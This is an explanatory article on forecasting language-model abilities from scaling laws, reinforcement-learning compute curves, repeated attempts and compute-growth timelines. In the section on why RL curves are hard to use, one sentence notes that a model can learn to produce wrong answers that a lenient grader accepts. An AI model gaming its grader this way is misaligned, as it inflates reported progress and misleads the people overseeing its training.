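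Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on as many as 350 billion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct law and 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-stage method. They attribute the larger errors to the extra stage, which turns a small error in the predicted loss into a larger one in the score.

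Errors in the predicted loss can't be the whole explanation, because the step from loss to accuracy can go badly wrong by itself. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) removed the first stage's error by giving the logistic curve each model's true loss, and its accuracy predictions were still off by an average of 3.6 points across 66 tasks. Their test was harder in one respect, since it included models trained on different data from those used to fit the curve.

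The direct law's fit leaves out runs that score less than 5 points above chance, because their scores are too noisy. In the invented example, that would exclude the models at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP, so nobody could make a forecast until the score had clearly begun to rise. The law also assumes a fixed training recipe, data mixture and number of tokens per parameter. A longer version with separate terms for parameters and tokens allows the number of tokens per parameter to vary. Its average error is 1.8 points on its own held-out runs.

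### Learning from other people's models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models for every question. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing ones instead. Models from different developers don't fall on one curve when plotted against compute, because some developers use compute more efficiently. The method gets around this in three steps:

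1. Collect the scores of many models on simple benchmarks. The team used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks.
2. Reduce the scores to a few underlying measures of ability. Three measures accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone, a kind of general ability, for nearly 80%.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve from these measures to the score on a more difficult task.

Within each model family, the general measure rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger models would perform on four tasks from the list of emergent abilities. Their predictions were typically off by 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 when they used training compute alone. Plotting so many models showed that the supposed jumps were steep but smooth curves. They suggest that some abilities had looked discontinuous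 because earlier graphs included only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. On AgentBench, which tests whether models can carry out tasks over many rounds of action, curves fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of the best ones, including GPT-4, to within about 1.5 points.

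However, the method needs the target model's scores on the simple benchmarks. It can predict how a finished model will do on a new and expensive test, but it can't by itself predict how a model will do before it is trained. For that, a laboratory would first have to forecast the simple benchmark scores from compute within its own family of models.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. They use results from several thousand public models to estimate a boundary that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH. Before post-training, models were already close to the boundary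 on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. For those two skills, a forecast of the pretrained model's scores would therefore greatly underestimate the performance users eventually get.

The team fitted the boundary to models released in one period and checked it against models released in the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the line was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the share could never be more than 2 points too high, and at 96% twice as many models as intended would have beaten the boundary. The fitted curve was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. On mathematics, the boundary kept rising from one period to the next as post-training improved. The check used only levels of compute found in both periods, so it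 shows how well the boundary holds over time, not how far it extends to larger models.

### A network that forecasts other networks

Hu and colleagues train a small neural network to forecast a model's scores instead of using a fixed formula. Its inputs are the model's scores so far and the probability the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. They trained the network on data from 144 public runs in the *DataDecide* collection. After seeing the first fifth of a new run, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 2.0 points. It also worked for models up to twelve times larger than any in its training data, for one that is not a pure transformer, and for tasks left out of its training.

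About 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve came from giving the network the task's earlier scores. The rest came from the token probabilities, and adding only the average loss gave no benefit. Recent scores on a task evidently predict its next scores much better than loss does. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and its 80% prediction intervals contained the true score 78% of the time. However, it forecasts only the rest of a model's training run once that run has begun, up to five times the compute already used.

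| Method | Data for the fit | Range of the forecast | Error | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Own runs up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 4.4 to 4.7 points | The intermediate quantity must track the score |
| Direct | Own runs up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 to 2.0 points | Same recipe and data, with scores already above chance |
| Observational | 47 weaker public models in the main test, fewer for arithmetic | Stronger public models | 6 to 11 points on four emergent tasks | The target's simpler scores must be known |
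| Boundary | Public models from one period | The next period, at the same compute | Share below the line within 2 points on four of six tests | Post-training must not improve much |
| Learned network | 144 public runs, up to a billion parameters | The last four fifths of a run | 2.0 points | The run must have started, and the test must be a classification task |

The errors are not directly comparable because each team used different tasks and a different kind of test. The direct law and the learned network have the smallest errors but also make the shortest forecasts. Delphi's forecast of loss, by comparison, covered a 300-fold increase in compute.

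### Tasks that do not follow the curve

The strongest evidence that task scores are hard to forecast from loss comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined each of the 46 tasks in an earlier study, whose results had suggested that performance follows loss in a simple way. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

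When scores fall as models grow, the pattern is called inverse scaling. Some of these declines later reverse, producing a U-shaped curve, as GPT-4's success at hindsight neglect showed. The choice of questions can contribute to such patterns. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, uses questions selected because GPT-3 models got them wrong. Wei and colleagues report that even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it.

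The set-up of an experiment can change the trend too. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the earlier study. They followed a clean curve in the *DataDecide* models, which were tested with more answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in the *DataDecide* models only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two public collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, by how well they answered questions about a passage. At a given loss on web text, the RedPajama models appeared to do better, but at a given loss on computer code, the C4 models did, even though the models and their answers were the same in both comparisons.

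The findings of Krajewski and colleagues hardly contradict those of Lourie and colleagues, although Krajewski's team presents its law as a challenge to claims of unreliability. Lourie's team asked how many of a broad set of tasks show a regular trend. Krajewski's team took twelve popular benchmarks, trained every model in the main experiment with one recipe on one mixture of data, and left out the scores closest to chance. The two teams also define regularity differently. Lourie's team counts a task as predictable if its scores form a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and classes a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. Krajewski's law is designed to fit S-shapes, so it could succeed on some of the tasks that Lourie's team counts as failures, though not on those with U-shaped trends.

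Krajewski and colleagues accept much of this, writing that predictability begins only above a threshold that differs between tasks, and only for a fixed mixture of data. Their results refute the claim that scores are always too noisy to forecast, but they don't show that researchers can predict when models will gain a particular ability that none has yet. Researchers could test how far the law extends by fixing the threshold in advance, applying the law to all 46 tasks, and counting both the successes and the tasks that never qualify.

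The Apple results also show how much benchmark scores depend on the training data. Judging by the reported errors on GSM8K, Apple's larger models solved nearly 60% of the problems, although none used more than about 4 × 10²² FLOP. Delphi's largest model used 10²³ FLOP and solved 25.9%. A tenth of Apple's training tokens came from a collection of mathematical reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference, though the two teams may also have run the test differently. A curve fitted to predict GSM8K scores from compute in one series of models would give badly wrong predictions for the other.

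### Equal loss, equal ability

Forecasting is easier when the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, on general text and on the correct answers to benchmark questions. For models trained on the same data, the two losses followed nearly the same curve regardless of model size, architecture or optimiser settings, but changing the data shifted the curve.

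Some of their models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, show both effects. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value, C4 is a more general collection of web pages, and the Pile mixes many kinds of text.

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
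| FineWeb-Edu | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Transformer | 3.41 | 4.68 |

Replacing a transformer with Mamba changes the last column by at most 0.16, while replacing C4 with FineWeb-Edu changes it by at least 0.74, with almost no change in the loss on general text. The models trained on the Pile predict general text best but do much worse on the benchmark questions than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

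Models with different depths and widths also stayed on the same curve. This counts against Liu's suggestion that wide and deep models with equal loss have different strengths, although an average over several tests could hide such a difference. The rule may have exceptions, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a training method that changes how loss translates into accuracy by starting with a shallow network and gradually adding layers. They also measure ability by the loss on correct answers, which can improve while the score stays at chance, as their ARC-Challenge result shows.

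In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues call this regularity the perplexity-capability correspondence. It let them compare pre-norm and post-norm by loss without knowing which abilities a model would have at a given loss.

The correspondence between loss and test scores lets a forecaster predict a model's scores only from those of earlier models with the same loss. If the best model so far has a loss of 2.00, a forecaster can't use it to tell what a loss of 1.90 will bring until someone has trained and tested a model that reaches 1.90. Those results then apply to later models trained on the same data. But developers keep changing their data, often because better data is the most effective way to improve the scores, and each change makes earlier results a less reliable guide.

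### Abilities without a test

All these methods start from an existing benchmark. Wei and colleagues pointed to dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models had scored no better than chance, and called them prime candidates for future emergence. A laboratory can keep a similar list and watch for a rise in the probability its models assign to the right answers, before scores improve.

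Researchers can't forecast how well a model will do at something nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues stress that people can give a language model any input, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone happens to ask the right question, even after the model is in use. The makers of the game AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, and players soon found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject they liked.

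## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The pretraining law has two inputs, parameters and tokens, and neither changes once pretraining ends. Since 2024, much of the progress in language models has come after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and inference compute, which the law leaves out. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, or attempts the same problem many times.

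Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical form of reinforcement learning for mathematics. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems.
2. A grader checks the answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. For each problem, the training program subtracts the average reward from the reward of every attempt.
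4. The program changes the parameters so that the tokens of better-than-average attempts become more probable and those of worse attempts less probable.

Such training can take a model from solving a problem one time in ten to nearly always solving it, without making it any better at predicting text that people wrote. The law also doesn't account for the length of a model's answers. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 100 times the compute of writing a 100-token answer, but N, D and the predicted loss are the same in both cases.

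### Equal loss, unequal ability

Models trained on the same data with equal loss have similar abilities only if their later training is also similar. The clearest evidence comes from two company posts in late 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He compared those losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below appear in a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

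| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so only losses from the same company are comparable. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which had almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. The 22-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o includes the effects of both reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which can't be separated using the table.

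OpenAI's losses are open to some doubt because the company measured them on a small set of its own unpublished code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also raises the concern that a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o might have distorted the series, though this gives no reason to doubt the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. The same post concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

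### From the o1 charts to a saturating curve

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and also with the logarithm of the compute used to answer. The compute axes had no numbers, so outsiders could see the trend but couldn't use it to forecast a particular run. The trend must also flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

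Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate on problems kept out of training, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

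Well above C_mid, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), a power law like the one by which pretraining loss approaches its floor. Well below C_mid, the gain is approximately (A − R₀)(C / C_mid)^B. In that range, a high ceiling with a late midpoint can give the same curve as a low ceiling with an early one, so researchers can't determine the ceiling from a run that stops well below C_mid, however precisely they measure it.

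The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The team held back 1,000 mathematics problems, measured the pass rate on them every 100 training steps, and usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. For the largest test, it fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The measured pass rates closely followed the prediction. In a second test, on a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. The team used three independent runs to estimate the error in a fitted ceiling, which was about ±0.02.

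These extrapolations cover factors of two and three, compared with 300 for Delphi and 10,000 for GPT-4, and they predict the rest of a run that has already started. This can be an easy test when the pass rate is near its ceiling. With the study's fitted ceiling of 0.61 and an assumed starting pass rate of 0.30, B of 1 and C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate would be 0.58 at 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.60 at 100,000. A forecast of no change would be wrong by about 0.013, which is less than the error in the ceiling.

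The curves may be more useful for choosing between training methods. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better at small compute budgets had lower ceilings, so the curves crossed, as they can in pretraining. Other changes that researchers had expected to raise the final pass rate, such as reordering the problems or penalising long answers, mainly changed how quickly a model approached the ceiling. But even in the smaller tests, some designs became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, so the team made its first comparisons at about that budget.

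### Dividing a reinforcement-learning budget

In pretraining, a developer divides compute between parameters and tokens. In reinforcement learning, the developer also chooses how many problems to use in each round, how many attempts to make at each one, how long the attempts can be and how many rounds to run. The model's attempts become its training data, so a bad choice also affects the data it learns from later.

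*IsoCompute Playbook* (March 2026) looks for rules for these choices and finds that the results depend on how the starting model interacts with the set of problems, as well as on total compute. With a stable training recipe, however, the best settings change predictably with the compute budget. If the budget allows only a few training steps, developers should use it to cover more problems. As the number of steps grows, they should make more attempts at each problem.

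*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) comes closer to the procedure used for pretraining. The researchers searched for the best settings at small and medium compute budgets, fitted power laws to them, and then used the IsoFLOP method to find the best model size for each budget. They tested the resulting laws at ten times the compute, where they could still find the true optimum by experiment. At 100 times the compute this was no longer feasible, so they trained one large model with the recommended size and settings and compared its performance with the forecast. This can show that the run went as expected, but not whether another configuration would have done better.

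Model size also affects how much compute reinforcement learning needs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to include Khatri's study) reports that the larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with one sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A developer who extrapolates only the smaller model's curve may therefore spend heavily on training that a better starting model would have made unnecessary.

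Grading also takes compute. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one using almost no compute, but checking each step of the reasoning may require another large model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes grading compute in the total budget and tests whether it changes the best way to divide the rest. Pretraining needs no separate grading step, because the next token of the text is already the right answer.

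### How repeated attempts change the curve

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

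Suppose that a larger pretraining run raises p, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, from 0.1% to 1%. With one attempt per problem, the score rises by less than a percentage point, but with 100 attempts it rises from 9.5% to 63%. The score therefore rises much more steeply with pretraining when the model has more attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect on the GSM8K word problems with the Pythia models. As they allowed more attempts, the exponent of their compute law rose from about 0.12 to 0.38, but the steeper curve was harder to forecast. With 10,000 attempts, a reliable prediction needed data from models within a factor of about 30 of the target's compute, instead of about 100.

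Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, so it describes what a user gets only when something can pick out the right attempt. A proof checker or a good set of software tests can do this. In other cases the user needs a vote among the attempts or a second model to choose one. OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, a gain of 9 percentage points for 64 times the compute. Using a trained scoring model to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

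### Why these curves are harder to use

The ceiling of a reinforcement-learning curve depends much more on the training method than does the floor of a pretraining law, which is meant to represent the unpredictability of the text. Khatri and colleagues traced one low ceiling to rounding errors. Their system used one program to generate attempts and another to learn from them, and rounding made the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Before that correction, a forecaster could easily have mistaken the software problem for a limit on what the model could learn.

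The unit of compute can also be misleading. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, which include the time chips spend waiting, and one of their improvements made training more efficient largely by reducing this idle time. A laboratory with different chips or software would get a different curve even if its model learned the same amount from each attempt.

The ceiling of 0.61 also applies only to one set of problems, and easier problems would give a higher one. The survey reports that mathematics and code each followed their own curve when the team trained a model on both. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, according to 机器之心, so it has no single pass rate to extrapolate. The curve can also rise without the model getting better at the task, if the grader accepts some wrong answers and the model learns to produce them.

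Pretraining loss gave researchers a common measure for comparing models, at least those trained on the same text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how useful it still is. Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their pretraining loss and release date. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.90. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the overall rate of improvement among the best open-weight models (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

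Loss is still informative, but a forecast based on loss alone would miss about half of the annual improvement. The release date in Ivanov's analysis represents everything that changed over time at a given loss, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better data for later training. Ivanov notes that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

### Ord's cost argument

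Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who also wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, argues that these newer forms of scaling are very expensive. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how, after GPT-4, developers made little progress scaling up pretraining and turned to reinforcement learning instead. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information.

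The model often learns less than that. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each attempt's reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from them. This happens 85% of the time when each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and 98% of the time when the chance is 0.1%.

Ord also argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. Longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, while training is a one-time expense. Ord estimates from the o1 charts that ten times the reinforcement-learning compute gives about the same gain as three times the inference compute. Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would therefore take roughly 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute.

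The early gains took relatively little extra compute because reinforcement learning started from a small base. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. Multiplying that by ten would increase total training compute by only a third. A second tenfold increase would multiply the total by 3.5, and the one after that by eight. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and the capability score rose by 6.5 points. If each further gain of that size takes another tenfold increase, a company can't afford many more such gains.

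Falling prices are one way to offset this. If the price of a given quality of reasoning falls tenfold a year, an answer that needs 100 times as much reasoning will cost the same in two years as an ordinary answer does today. But the next improvement will still take the same multiple of compute, so developers need prices to keep falling to continue at the same pace.

Distillation is a stronger reply because it can replace repeated computation with a one-time computation. A developer lets a model reason at length, keeps the successful answers and trains a later model on them. The later model may find the same answers with much less reasoning, and can use long reasoning for harder problems. Ord's comparison of the two kinds of scaling leaves out this feedback between them. How far this feedback can go depends on whether a grader can identify the long answers worth keeping.

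Some answers are also valuable enough that their cost hardly matters. An open problem in mathematics has to be solved only once, so a proof can be worth a very large amount of reasoning. The same argument applies to drug designs and perhaps to new training methods, but it hardly applies to routine work that an assistant has to do cheaply all day.

The 2026 data on training compute are evidence against the more pessimistic version of Ord's argument. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, often much less. GPT-4's training compute was about a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Yet the capability score rose from 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. This gain evidently did not require a training run thousands of times larger, and Kaplan attributes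 it mainly to algorithmic progress.

But the data don't show that reinforcement learning itself now takes little compute. The figures for single runs leave out experiments, the generation of training data, and the compute used per answer. Pretraining also started to improve quickly again. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 between the same two models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Ord may therefore be right about how much compute it takes to scale reinforcement learning and inference, but too pessimistic about total progress, because better methods made up the difference.

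### Who expected reasoning models

Some researchers had expected more inference compute to improve performance. In 2021 Andy Jones fitted scaling laws to programs that play the board game Hex and found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute used during play. Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that search before each move, joined OpenAI in 2023 with the stated aim of making such methods general. Neither predicted when language models would benefit or gave a way to calculate by how much. Jones's ratio applied to a game with exact rules and a definite winner, and nobody knew what the ratio would be for language.

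Small experiments could easily have been misleading. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that writing out the reasoning helped only models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Reinforcement learning also needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, because a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. A laboratory that tested the idea on a series of small models would have seen little benefit at any size and might have predicted the same for larger models.

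The timing of the speedup depended on what each company chose to do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, still active in 2026), nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models began improving faster, by a similar factor, only in late 2025. One possible explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, although others credit help from coding agents. If the first explanation is right, two companies with broadly similar technology got the same boost more than a year apart, and no curve fitted to compute could have predicted either date.

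Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to OpenAI's loss chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. For reasoning models, pretraining loss would not have been enough to predict capabilities. A forecaster in early 2024 with a perfect pretraining scaling law could have predicted GPT-4.5's loss, but would have had no reason to expect a model with GPT-4o's loss to outperform GPT-4.5.

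## Turning compute into dates

A scaling law doesn't include time, so the re-fitted Chinchilla law gives the same loss, 1.912, for a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 or in 2043. To predict when models will reach a given loss, a forecaster also needs to know how fast spending rises, how fast chips get cheaper and how fast methods improve.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) adds time to the scaling law by assuming a fixed yearly budget of power and an efficiency that doubles β times a year. After t years, the total compute is 1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2) times what it was at the start. With Lu's exponent fixed at 0.063, the loss above the floor falls by 14% in ten years if efficiency never improves, 25% if it doubles every two years and 37% if it doubles every year.

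### Effective compute

Forecasters usually combine the growth rates into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. If this year's methods need a tenth of the compute that last year's needed for the same result, then 10²⁶ FLOP this year is worth 10²⁷ at last year's efficiency. The rates multiply:

g = s × h × a

Here s is the yearly growth in spending on a training run, h is the growth in chip performance per dollar and a is algorithmic progress. An R-fold rise takes ln R / ln g years.

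Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5 for s and 1.49 for h. Their product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch measures directly. A recent best guess for a is 10. With these values, effective compute grows about 50-fold a year, and a hundredfold rise takes ln 100 / ln 50 = 1.18 years, or about 14 months. Counting from December 2026, that rise would be complete in February 2028.

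The value of a is by far the least certain. Its 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, and the older estimate of 3 is still widely used. In the table, training compute continues to grow fivefold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Hundredfold rise by | Millionfold rise by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | December 2028 | December 2032 |
| 3 times | 15 times | August 2028 | January 2032 |
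| 10 times | 50 times | February 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 50 times | 250 times | October 2027 | mid-2029 |

Uncertainty about how fast training compute grows matters much less here. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that training compute grows by a factor of four to six each year, and going from one end of that range to the other shifts the date of the hundredfold increase by only a month and a half.

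A forecaster can avoid part of this problem by extrapolating abilities directly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so at that pace another 28 points would take two years, whatever the value of a. But the value of a matters again once an input slows down. Suppose the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. The index then rises 18% more slowly if algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, and 26% more slowly if it is threefold.

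### Chips, power, data and money

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that compute will keep growing four to five times a year until 2030. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. The report examines each input to this growth and finds no compelling reason why any of them should stop the trend before then.

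| Limit | What the trend implies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $200 billion for the computing cluster behind one leading model | AI companies' revenue, which had been tripling every year, must keep growing fast |
| Power | Gigawatts for the largest models, with demand from frontier AI growing 2.1 times a year | Developers may have to spread one run over several sites |
| Chips | Installed capacity growing 2.3 times a year | This is slower than the growth in training compute |
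| Data | Training sets had been growing 2.7 times a year | Good human-written text is getting scarce, so developers need synthetic data, images and video |

According to the report, three developments could most plausibly break the trend: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which would speed up progress.

Newer data are most informative about chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total installed capacity has grown faster, at 3.3 times a year since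 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate.

Training compute has therefore been growing about twice as fast as the supply of new chips. This was possible partly because a frontier run occupied only about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity, and partly because runs kept getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the increase in length at 1.4 times a year, which would bring frontier runs to a full year in about 2029 (90% interval: 2026 to 2036). Longer runs are unlikely, since the chips and methods would be out of date by the end. Once runs stop getting longer, a frontier run's share of the world's chips has to double every year to keep the trend going. Starting from 2.5%, it would reach 10% in two years and 100% in a little over five. A single company would run out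 of chips much earlier, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025.

A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so developers have already planned most of what will be running in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site has overtaken it by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months.

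Compute for the largest known training runs may already be growing less than fivefold a year. Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the largest, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 47 times GPT-4's compute, and the two models were released three and a half years apart, so the company's record grew about threefold a year. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied it by 280. One company's record is weak evidence about the whole field, and about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate. But the slower growth fits what OpenAI did in 2025, when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and put more of its effort into post-training.

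### How fast methods improve

The standard historical estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Ho writes in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that algorithmic progress contributed less to performance over the decade than the growth of compute did.

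Several other estimates are close to Ho's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites one of about four times a year from Dario Amodei and one of about three times a year from a study of prices. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most such estimates rest on few data points and strong assumptions. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho describes a flaw in the 2024 study, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Across the studies that Ho collected, the error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's own tentative best guess, once post-training is included, is the tenfold rate used in the worked example.

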